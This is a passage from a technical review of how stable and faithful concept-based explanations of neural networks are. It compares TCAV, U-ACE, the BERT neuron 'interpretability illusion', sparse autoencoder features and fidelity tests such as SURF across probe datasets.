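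A more serious problem is that both calculations treat the resamples as independent trials, each with an error probability of $p$. That probability applies to fresh samples of images, but all 100 resamples reuse the same photographs. If those photographs happen to be unrepresentative, most of the resamples will repeat the error. If the resamples were independent, a researcher could make the guarantee as strong as desired by resampling more often, without collecting new photographs.

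The value of $p$ also depends on the margin $\Delta$, which is unknown. With 1,000 concepts and 500 images in the union, the theory gives a $p$ of 0.1 only if the best concept leads by an IoU of 0.20, and a label with an IoU below 0.20 can't have that lead. The set $S$ is still a useful list of labels that scored close to the best, but it shouldn't be read as a 95% confidence set.

### Concept vectors and TCAV scores

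TCAV draws its contrast images at random, so its results can vary even with the same model and concept examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a CAV, meaning the summed variances of its components, falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of contrast images grows. The proof covers logistic regression under some technical conditions, and similar results hold for support vector machines and for the difference of averages. Experiments with 10 to 300 contrast images fit the theory for image classifiers, language models, models that combine images and text, and a small network that predicts income from census data. More contrast images would therefore make the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for a concept more repeatable, but wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together.

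The TCAV score behaves differently because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose a zebra picture's sensitivity to "striped" would be 0.1 with unlimited contrast images, and that with 100 of them it varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is then positive 84% of the time. With 400 contrast images, the standard deviation halves and the sensitivity is positive 98% of the time. But if the true sensitivity is zero, the measured sensitivity is positive half the time, no matter how many images the researcher adds. In most of the experiments, the variance of the score stopped falling while the CAV kept getting steadier, which the researchers attribute to pictures whose true sensitivity is close to zero.

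Sampling noise should be strongest in the last layer before the class scores, which Piratla and colleagues used for their TCAV comparison. A single CAV's score there is always 0 or 1, so for a neutral concept it can switch between the two from one sample to the next. Many of the roughly 730 concepts are irrelevant to any given scene, so some of the 0.41 shift in TCAV's ranks between ADE20k and Pascal may be noise.

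The original remedy for sampling noise is to compute a CAV in each of several runs, using different contrast images each time, and average the scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* supports this, finding that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. If the supply of contrast images is fixed, the paper recommends dividing them among several runs to get a stable score, but using as many as possible in a single run to get a stable vector.

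Schnoor and colleagues object that dividing the images makes each CAV noisier, and propose using all the images for one CAV and changing the score instead. Each picture contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$ rather than 0 or 1, where $S$ is its sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the contribution changes around $S = 0$. With $\alpha = 10$, the two zebra pictures with sensitivities of 0.18 and −0.16 would contribute 0.96 and 0.05. If a third picture's sensitivity fell from 0.01 to −0.01, its contribution would fall from 0.54 to 0.46, compared with a fall from 1 to 0 under the original score. Assuming normally distributed noise, they prove that a suitable $\alpha$ gives the same average score as several runs, with no larger variance.

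The two recommendations are compatible, because dividing the images makes sense for the original score and is unnecessary with the smooth one. Both make the score more repeatable within one source of images. A smooth score would also keep truly neutral concepts near 0.5 with both ADE20k and Pascal, removing some of the spurious disagreement between the two datasets.

### U-ACE and concepts with little support

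U-ACE, the CLIP-based method of Piratla and colleagues, reduces the importance of uncertain concepts. Its concept scores start as CLIP's cosine similarity, $\cos\theta$, between the concept's name and each image. The method then tries to reproduce these scores from the activations of the model it is explaining. If the best attempt has a cosine similarity of $\cos\alpha$ with CLIP's scores, the concept score for the image is

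$$\cos\theta\cos\alpha \;\pm\; \sin\theta\sin\alpha .$$

With $\cos\theta = 0.25$, a good fit of 0.95 gives 0.24 ± 0.30, and a poor fit of 0.5 gives 0.13 ± 0.84. A poor fit can mean that the model doesn't represent the concept, or that the concept is hard to see in these images.

The next step is a linear regression of the model's class score on the concept scores. Before it looks at the data, U-ACE assumes that each weight is probably close to zero, and the larger a concept's average error $\epsilon$, the more strongly it assumes this. In statistical terms, the weight has a normal prior with mean zero and a variance proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For a single concept with scores $c$ and class scores $y$, the estimated weight is

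$$w = \frac{c \cdot y}{c \cdot c + \kappa\,\epsilon^2} ,$$

where the method tunes the constant $\kappa$ to the data. Let $c \cdot y$ be 50, $c \cdot c$ be 100 and $\kappa$ be 100. Ordinary regression gives a weight of 0.5 regardless of the error. U-ACE gives 0.46 if the average error is 0.30 and 0.29 if it is 0.84.

Piratla and colleagues give two mathematical reasons for shrinking weights in this way. The first is that a long vocabulary gives irrelevant concepts many chances to score highest. If each of 730 irrelevant concepts had a 99.9% chance of scoring below the relevant one, and their errors were independent, the relevant concept would score highest only 48% of the time ($0.999^{730}$).

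The other problem arises when the vocabulary contains only irrelevant concepts that are very similar to each other. Suppose two concept vectors point almost entirely in a direction the model ignores, with components of 0.02 and 0.01 in the direction it uses. A regression can reconstruct the class score from the tiny difference between them, with weights of 99 and −98. If noise swapped the two components, both weights would change sign. U-ACE would give both concepts a weight close to zero.

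Tests on small networks are consistent with this analysis. In the toy case with red and green in one class and blue and white in the other, Piratla and colleagues gave the explanation methods only the concepts "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green". Each includes a colour from both classes, so none should matter. Y-CBM, a CLIP-based method, gave them weights of −75.4, 21.9, −1.4 and −23.1, even though the first two mean the same thing, while the largest weight from U-ACE was 0.1.

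In another test, they trained three classifiers to separate cars from planes and pasted a letter, U or Z, into the corner of every picture. Depending on the classifier, the U was on all the cars, half of them or none. U-ACE and the other methods all found that the U mattered less for "car" when fewer cars carried it. As up to 50 animal names were added to the vocabulary, U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts highly, while Y-CBM and a similar method, O-CBM, got steadily worse.

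Shrinkage helps on most of these tests because the right weight for an irrelevant concept is zero. But it can't recover the right weight for a relevant concept that is missing from the probe dataset. In the toy case without red images, the model still uses red as much as green. U-ACE reported a large uncertainty for "red", so the difference between the two colours was not statistically significant. That result is sensible if the user sees the uncertainty. For its comparisons with other methods, however, U-ACE divides each weight by its standard deviation and ranks the concepts by the result, so a concept with a very uncertain weight ranks low, just as an irrelevant one does.

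The table shows how far these rankings moved when ADE20k and Pascal were swapped, and how far each method's rankings were from those of the regression on human labels. All values are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Method | Shift between ADE20k and Pascal | Distance from the regression, ADE20k | Distance from the regression, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on human labels | 0.41 | – | – |
| TCAV | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
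| O-CBM | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Y-CBM | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

U-ACE does best in every column, but its three values cover different sets of concepts. The distances cover the regression's top 20 concepts, whereas the shifts cover every concept with nonzero importance. If they all covered the same concepts, U-ACE's ranks could not stay within 0.09 and 0.11 of the regression's while the regression shifted by 0.41 unless U-ACE shifted by at least 0.41 − 0.09 − 0.11 = 0.21. It shifted by only 0.19. For the top 20, which are the concepts a user would read, U-ACE may therefore be less stable than 0.19 suggests, or the regression more stable than 0.41 suggests.

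The set of concepts with nonzero importance also depends on the method. U-ACE sets small weights to exactly zero if doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, so its average may cover fewer, better-supported concepts than the averages for other methods.

A test on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet gives better evidence that U-ACE does more than shrink. Piratla and colleagues used a vocabulary of 2,020 words and selected 40 classes for which annotators had already identified an incidental feature, such as a door in pictures of doormats. U-ACE placed the known feature among its top ten concepts for 25 classes, compared with 22 for Y-CBM and 14 for O-CBM. Among the top 50, the counts were 36 for U-ACE, 29 for Y-CBM and 31 for O-CBM. A method that merely shrank everything would not find more of these features. However, Piratla and colleagues did not count false discoveries or check that this network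 relies on each feature. They also did not repeat the test with a second probe dataset, which would have shown whether the features U-ACE finds also remain stable.

### A second set of stimuli as the unit of noise

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) includes the missing control in its method. The study examines OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, and its concepts are 188 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop. Code suits this control better than photographs because a program can generate it with chosen properties. Wilam's generator draws names, nesting, length and neighbouring statements at the rates found in about 253,000 public Python files. It records every draw, so the probe dataset's base rates and co-occurrences are known.

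Each element has two sets of prompts, one with the element in its normal role and one with the same word in a different role, such as "for" in a comment. The difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the usual spread of its activations on ordinary code, measures how strongly the neuron responds to the element. The list of these values for all 147,456 neurons is the element's profile.

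Wilam generates all these prompts twice, with the same settings but new random draws. The distance between the two resulting profiles, the "twin unit", is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)} ,$$

where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. The median cosine is 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. Any other difference between profiles can then be given as a multiple of this noise.

Next, Wilam reweights the prompts so that the logged properties occur in different proportions. This imitates a change of dataset while keeping the model, vocabulary and prompts the same. The profiles moved by a median of 2.34 twin units, more than twice the effect of drawing the prompts again, and only 4 of the 188 moved by less than one. More prompts from the same source would not have removed this shift, since in a test of 31 elements, a median of 56 of the 720 prompts was enough for a cosine of 0.99 with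 the full profile.

Co-occurrence also matters here, because Wilam tried to give both sets of prompts the same mix of neighbouring statements but did not fully succeed. Correcting the mismatch, which was possible for two elements, moved the "for" loop's profile by 2.95 twin units and the "with" statement's by 5.50.

The effect is still modest in absolute terms. The median cosine between the original and reweighted profiles was about 0.91, while the cosines between concept vectors from ADE20k and Pascal were near zero. Reweighting is a smaller change than using a new collection of photographs, and an average difference in activation should be more stable than a classifier's weights.

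The twin unit also understates the noise, as Wilam acknowledges. The two sets of prompts share the same eight basic shapes for each element and differ only in details such as names and numbers. If the shapes differed too, the twins would probably be further apart, and the same shift would measure fewer than 2.34 units. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, so part of the shift may be noise.

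The results come from one model and one programming language, but the same unit would work for photographs. A researcher could divide the distance between the ADE20k and Pascal explanations by the distance between explanations from two random samples of ADE20k, keeping all samples the same size.

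## Human readings of BERT neurons across four text collections

People can also name what a neuron responds to without concept labels, by reading the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers that other programs can use. They used four collections of English text, and the same neuron often seemed to respond to different things in different collections. Gaps in a vocabulary can explain why labels for vision neurons disagree, but not why these descriptions change, because readers can describe a pattern in any words they like.

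### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the standard BERT-base model without further training. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every sentence, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker. The researchers used these numbers to represent the sentence and treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. They did this for 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset called QNLI, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia text, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

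On Quora, the questions that most activate neuron 221 are about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader would probably conclude that the neuron responds to song titles, or to this way of asking a question. In QNLI, the top sentences begin with a date and report an event, such as Everton football club discussing a new stadium, a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, or the band Queen's manager announcing a record contract. In the top sentences from the novels, characters take a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

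Bolukbasi and colleagues print only three sentences from each of these collections, and all nine contain the name of a person, band or organisation. The neuron might therefore respond to something broader, such as proper names, but names are common in all kinds of text, so nine sentences are too few to tell.

### What the annotators found

To find out whether other neurons behave like this, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and found the ten sentences in a collection that activated each one most. Two annotators read each set of ten and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. As controls, they also read the top ten sentences for random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and sets of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences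 or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences showing the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't finding patterns in whatever they were shown. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can represent concepts in neatly separated directions and still have neurons that respond to several concepts, if those directions don't line up with the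 neurons.

The patterns often changed from one collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, though it is unclear how many neurons this covers. They report 25 neurons, but their results list 5 sets of sentences for Quora, 8 for QNLI, 6 for Wikipedia and 6 for the novels, which also add up to 25. The 25 are therefore probably sets, and there may have been as few as eight neurons. If there were eight, the 20 sets in which both annotators found a pattern would average 2.5 per neuron, the same as the number of distinct patterns. That would suggest that patterns hardly ever recurred in another collection, but this is a guess.

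The sample has only 25 neuron sets, so the true share with a pattern could be anywhere between about 59% and 93%. Neither this study nor the swap of ADE20k and Pascal included a control within one collection.

### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues' first explanation is that the four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, and the Quora sentences farthest in that direction, which activate the neuron most, can be quite different from the sentences farthest in that direction among the novels.

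A neuron's "top ten" sentences are also relative to the collection, much like Network Dissection's threshold. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of collections, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, even the weakest of one collection's top ten sentences activated the neuron more than the strongest sentence from the other. Some of the patterns therefore come from sentences that activate the neuron only moderately compared with another collection's top ten.

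The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, which explains why their patterns differ but not why there are patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the extreme end of a collection's activations will tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does. To test this, they measured how similar each top sentence was to its ten nearest neighbours in the collection and how similar the top sentences were to each other. They then calculated the overlap between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.

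The average overlap was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). Within single collections, the difference was significant for Quora and the novels but not for QNLI or Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from this local similarity. The result suggests that local similarity contributes, but an overlap of 0.026 is too small to show that it is the main cause. The size of the overlap also depends on how finely they divided the distributions into bars, so the two averages are informative mainly in comparison with each other.

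Unusual sentences also have a large influence on the neurons' top tens. On Quora, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The next two most frequent questions are about songs and a television series, so the song questions for neuron 221 may partly reflect which Quora questions are unusual. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the illusion persisted whether they removed the most distant 1% or 10%.

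The annotators are another source of error. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 38% of the random sets, and the average number of patterns seen per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across the six annotators.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
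- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one collection occupies. Mathematics might become more common in that direction among Quora questions but not among sentences from novels.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, and no direction leads steadily to more of them.

Readers can't easily tell from a neuron's top sentences whether it has a global concept. Even if it does, the sentences may also have something else in common, and readers may notice that instead. And if a direction combines ten global concepts but each sentence expresses only one, the top ten sentences could express ten different concepts, and a reader would see no pattern.

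Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for global concepts by counting words. They sorted a collection's sentences by how strongly each one activated a neuron, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Five groups in random order would show such a trend 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time. They tested all 768 neurons with the 915 words and symbols that appear at least 100 times in every collection.

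| Number of collections | Pairs of neuron and word with a trend in all of them | With a trend in the same direction in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | – |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 5.9–10.7% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 2.4–3.7% |
| Four | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The ranges cover the different choices of collections, and the last column is the sum of Bolukbasi and colleagues' separate figures for rising and falling words. Only about 6% to 8% of the trends in any one collection also appear in the other three, so a researcher who found a trend in one collection would usually be wrong to expect it in all four.

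Still, the trends found in all four collections are very unlikely to be chance. More than three quarters of them have the same direction in every collection, whereas only one in eight would if the direction in one collection gave no information about the others. Agreement is also higher between similar collections. Pairs with a trend in both QNLI and Wikipedia, which contain the same kind of text, had the same direction about 98% of the time, compared with about 80% for QNLI and the novels. BERT seems to have some global directions, even though its neurons' top sentences suggest different concepts in different collections.

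These global directions mostly concern grammar and style. The opening parenthesis has the most trends across all four collections, with 125 neurons, followed by "can" with 120 and "is" with 99. "God" and "she" are also among the top twenty. Common words pass the test more easily because their counts vary less by chance. A word that occurs only 100 times has about 20 occurrences in each group, so chance can easily put two groups out of order and make a real trend fail. The 1.9% is therefore probably too low for rarer words. The test also ignores the size of a trend, so a very common word can pass with a tiny but steady change.

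The word counts cover a neuron's whole range of activation, while the annotators saw only the top ten sentences. Both use a single summary of each sentence from BERT's final layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the same illusion occurs there, but they did not examine the activations for individual words.

### Mixed text collections

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and Oikarinen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their study. Some researchers instead combine different kinds of text into one collection. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that predict the next word. They used 10,000 passages from The Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing, and argue that their approach may avoid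 the illusion partly because of this variety. In each of the 50 cases they checked, the passages that most activated a neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile, and from about four on average.

A mixed collection doesn't remove the problem, however. If a neuron's ten strongest activations lie between 0.5 and 0.6 on Quora and between 0.7 and 0.8 on QNLI, the top ten from the combined collection will all come from QNLI. The reader will see one consistent pattern and miss the one in Quora. BERT's ranges didn't overlap in 62% of comparisons, so this would happen often. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. A researcher can avoid this by reading the top examples from each part of the combined collection separately.

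Neo and colleagues' other argument is stronger. They studied only "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match the model's representation of a particular word, so high activation makes the model more likely to predict that word. This label comes from the weights, so it would be the same for any collection of text. But it describes only a neuron's effect on the output, not which inputs activate it. They then used GPT-4 to describe the contexts in which attention heads, another part of the network, activate these neurons. Those descriptions depend on the text, and for GPT-2 Large, predictions of a head's activity on new passages based on them scored only 0.575 on average, where guessing scores about 0.5.

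*NeuronScope* (2026) also combines sources, using chat conversations and web pages to explain neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It allows a neuron to have several concepts and counts them, which seems sensible given the BERT results. If it also recorded the source of each concept, it could show whether chats and web pages produce different concepts.

### BERT neurons without a text collection

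Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried to do without a text collection. They started with a random input and adjusted it step by step to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. The result could be any mixture of the 30,522 items in BERT's vocabulary and didn't have to be a real word. They did this for 924 neurons across all 12 layers. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most effective real word for each neuron.

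The optimised inputs were also hard to match to words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Baeumel and colleagues found inputs that resembled words only when they optimised for groups of about 250 to 450 neurons at once, which suggests that BERT represents a word by a pattern across many neurons.

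Baeumel and colleagues argue that real words can't give a faithful interpretation of a neuron if they produce only 3% of its possible activation. But BERT never receives artificial mixtures like the optimised inputs when it processes text, so the other 97% may have little to do with how it works in practice. Baeumel and colleagues also compared the optimised inputs only with single words, and whole sentences might activate the neurons more. They write that none of the concepts the earlier study found in the four collections reflects what the neurons encode. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who ran that study, were less pessimistic because they also found evidence of global directions.

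### Sparse autoencoder features with four text collections

Recent work on language models often explains features instead of neurons. These features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 wrote descriptions that matched the activity of more than 1,000 GPT-2 neurons well, but it failed for the vast majority. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, random features were easier to interpret on average than random neurons. Most of the features also differed from existing neurons, since 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

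van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, come closest to repeating the BERT experiment with features, although a language model does the reading. They took features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and had Gemini Flash describe what the ten most activating passages for each feature had in common. They repeated this with The Pile, web pages from a collection called C4, Wikipedia and computer code. About 190 features per model were active in all four. For comparison, they also described features several times using different passages from The Pile, had another language model write the descriptions, and had Gemini Flash reword them.

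The table shows the average cosine similarity between two descriptions of the same feature.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| The passages from The Pile | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| The language model that wrote the description | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| The text collection | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Changing the passages within The Pile is the control the BERT study lacked. Relative to rewording alone, changing the collection reduced the similarity about twice as much as changing the passages. The collection therefore seems to matter beyond the choice of examples, but the comparison isn't exact, because van der Ben and colleagues drew the control's ten passages at random from a feature's top 100 and always used the top ten for the four collections. They also don't report the similarity between descriptions of unrelated features, so we can't tell whether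 a similarity of 0.84 means that two descriptions largely agree or have little in common.

They mainly wanted to know how well the descriptions predict a feature's activity. They scored this in four ways and asked whether a feature that scores well with one collection also scores well with the others. They measured this consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features and about 0 if none does. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 when the collection changed, depending on the model and the score, and from −0.08 to 0.35 when only the passages changed. They consider anything below 0.5 poor.

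A feature may respond to something that appears mainly in one kind of text, so low consistency between collections isn't always a fault. But van der Ben and colleagues also found little agreement between The Pile and C4, both general collections. With one of the scores, the ten best features from each overlapped less than they would by chance. The researchers attribute this to sampling noise.

The scoring may be part of the problem. With the same scoring method, the average score over all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five random draws of passages from The Pile. Random draws should hardly change an average over more than 200 features, so something that affected all the features in a draw must have changed. For one feature, the five descriptions were nearly identical, but their scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the passages used for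 scoring caused this variation. The low consistency is therefore weak evidence about whether the features mean different things in different collections, and the similarity of the descriptions is better evidence.

Another disadvantage of autoencoder features is that they depend on the random starting values used in training, whereas BERT's neurons are a fixed part of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different starting values. In one case, using Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Similarly, random directions in BERT produced as many readable patterns as its neurons.

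## Tests of concept explanations against the model's own behaviour

When two probe datasets give conflicting explanations of one model, the more sensible explanation is not necessarily the more accurate one, because classifiers also pick up cues that a person would ignore. In the ImageNet test by Piratla and colleagues, for example, annotators had already identified snow as an incidental feature of the class "shovel". For the hockey arena, the ADE20k list, which includes ice rink and scoreboard, looks much more sensible than Pascal's, which includes "plaything" and "road". But the ADE20k list might describe the model badly even if it fits hockey arenas, so we have to compare both lists with the model's behaviour.

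### Retraining the last layer on the probe images

The fidelity of an explanation is the share of the model's predictions that it reproduces. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to estimate the highest fidelity possible with each probe dataset. They replaced the last layer of their Places365 classifier, which turns 512 activations into 365 class scores, with one trained on the probe images to imitate the original predictions. The new layer matched 63.7% of those predictions when trained on Pascal and 75.7% when trained on ADE20k.

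They call these numbers a strict upper bound on how much of the model a concept-based explanation can account for. The new layer uses the network's own activations, which contain much more detail than a list of labelled concepts, so an explanation limited to the labels should do no better.

The bound is less strict than that. The original last layer has the same form as the new one and reproduces the model's predictions perfectly on any images, so the new layer's errors come from too little training data. It has about 187,000 weights, and Pascal provides only about 6,100 images for fitting them. A regression on a short list of concepts has far fewer weights and could, in principle, do better with so few images. The percentages measure how well each probe dataset determines the model's last layer. ADE20k has almost twice as many images as Pascal, which may explain part of its 12-point lead.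 Repeating the test with ADE20k reduced to Pascal's size would show how much.

Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with a concept bottleneck model for the bird species in CUB, using CUB's own test set as the probe dataset. The new layer reached 89.3%, although the test set has 5,794 photographs, fewer than either scene collection. This suggests that similarity to the training data matters as well as size. But the task was also easier, because the bird model's last layer has only 112 inputs and 200 classes.

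These ceilings rate datasets rather than explanations, so we can't use them to decide which hockey-arena list is right. A more direct test would be to label a third set of images and see which list better predicts the model's output on it. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't do this. Even the list that predicts better might cite the wrong cause, since "lamp" can predict "bedroom" well for a model that only detects nightstands.

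An explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions and still be of little help to people. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts they saw in a photograph and guess which of four classes the model had predicted. They used only photographs for which the correct concepts gave the model's class the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept correctly could find the answer. People guessed correctly 64.8% of the time with eight concepts, and 60.0% of the time with ten example images of each class and no concepts. They marked only 71.7% of the concepts present when given a list of eight, and 56.8% when given a list of 32.

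### A measure of unfaithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a stricter fidelity test called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. They apply it to methods that find their own concepts in a network's activations, without human labels. Such a method gives each class $i$ a set of concept vectors $V_i$ and an importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ for each concept $k$. SURF adds these up in the simplest way,

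$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k ,$$

where $h$ is the image's activations in the final layer and $P(h; V_i)_k$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in them. The result $\hat{y}_i$ should equal the model's score for the class. The sum has the same form as the weighted "bedroom" list, and it has no extra parameters that could compensate for a bad explanation.

SURF then compares the two sets of scores over all classes. The score error is the average absolute difference between them. For the probability error, Kumar and Ahuja turn the scores into probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible value. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2.

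Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation consists of the weights of the model's last layer, split into a direction and a length for each class. They made a second explanation by replacing the lengths with random importances, and a third by randomising the directions as well. Two older measures failed this test. One gave a perfect score even when the importances were random. A version of the other found the right class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the fully random one.

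The table shows the SURF results for these three explanations and seven published methods, all for a ResNet50 that classifies pictures of objects into the Caltech-101 dataset's classes.

| Explanation | Same top class as the model (%) | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Correct directions, random importances | 97.5 | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Fully random | 1.3 | 3.17 | 0.883 |
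| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2 | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7 | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4 | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9 | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3 | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2 | 3.40 | 0.932 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. On both error measures, CRAFT, C-SHAP and CDISCO did about as badly as random vectors. The gap between methods was even larger for a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's was off by 32.6.

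CRAFT's errors may be partly due to the scale of its scores. It finds the model's top class for 90.6% of images, but its errors are about what an explanation would get if all its scores were close to zero. Its importances come from a sensitivity analysis and may be too small to serve as weights in this sum, in which case multiplying them by a constant would reduce the errors. Scale can't be the whole problem, though, because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant wouldn't change their rank correlation with the model's class scores. That correlation is only 0.07 for CRAFT, compared with 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

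The row with random importances is the most useful for conflicting explanations. The explanations in that row matched the model's top class 97.5% of the time, even though their importances had nothing to do with the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured their ceilings by top-class agreement, so two explanations with very different weights could both score well on such a test.

Kumar and Ahuja did not vary the probe dataset. SURF works only for the final layer, but it could be used to compare explanations built from ADE20k and Pascal vectors, since both sets of vectors belong to that layer. The result would depend on the images used for scoring, because both errors are averages over images.

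### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also propose a test based on how easy a concept is to learn. If a model recognises bedrooms by their beds, it presumably learns to recognise beds first, so "bed" should be easier to learn than "bedroom". A concept that is harder to learn than a class is therefore a doubtful explanation for that class.

Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a ResNet18 predicted the concepts, and the scene classifier itself predicted the scene classes. Both were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain something above those that don't. Average precision tends to be lower for rare things, so the scores were normalised to treat everything as equally common. The median normalised score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In CUB, it was 2.3% for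 the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species.

A low median would matter little if explanations used only the easiest concepts. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained ten random scene classes with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder. Of the 50 top concepts, five for each class, 36 were harder to learn than the class. Three of the classes look like this:

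| Scene class (normalised average precision, %) | Top concepts |
|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3) | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Art gallery (27.4) | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. For the art gallery, this rule would keep "binder" and remove "painting" and "sculpture". They say that being easy to learn is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient, so passing the rule doesn't show that "binder" is correct.

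A model can rely on concepts that are harder to learn than the class it predicts, because it can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable prediction. Suppose that half of all pictures show kitchens, and that each of nine objects appears independently in 90% of the kitchens and 10% of the other rooms. The network has a detector for each object that is right 80% of the time, and it predicts "kitchen" when at least five detectors fire. It will be right about 94% of the time. But no one can use these detectors to tell whether a picture contains a particular object, such as a stove, with more than 90% accuracy. Even someone who knew which pictures were kitchens could do no better than guess that every kitchen has a stove and no other room does, so each of the nine objects is harder to learn than "kitchen".

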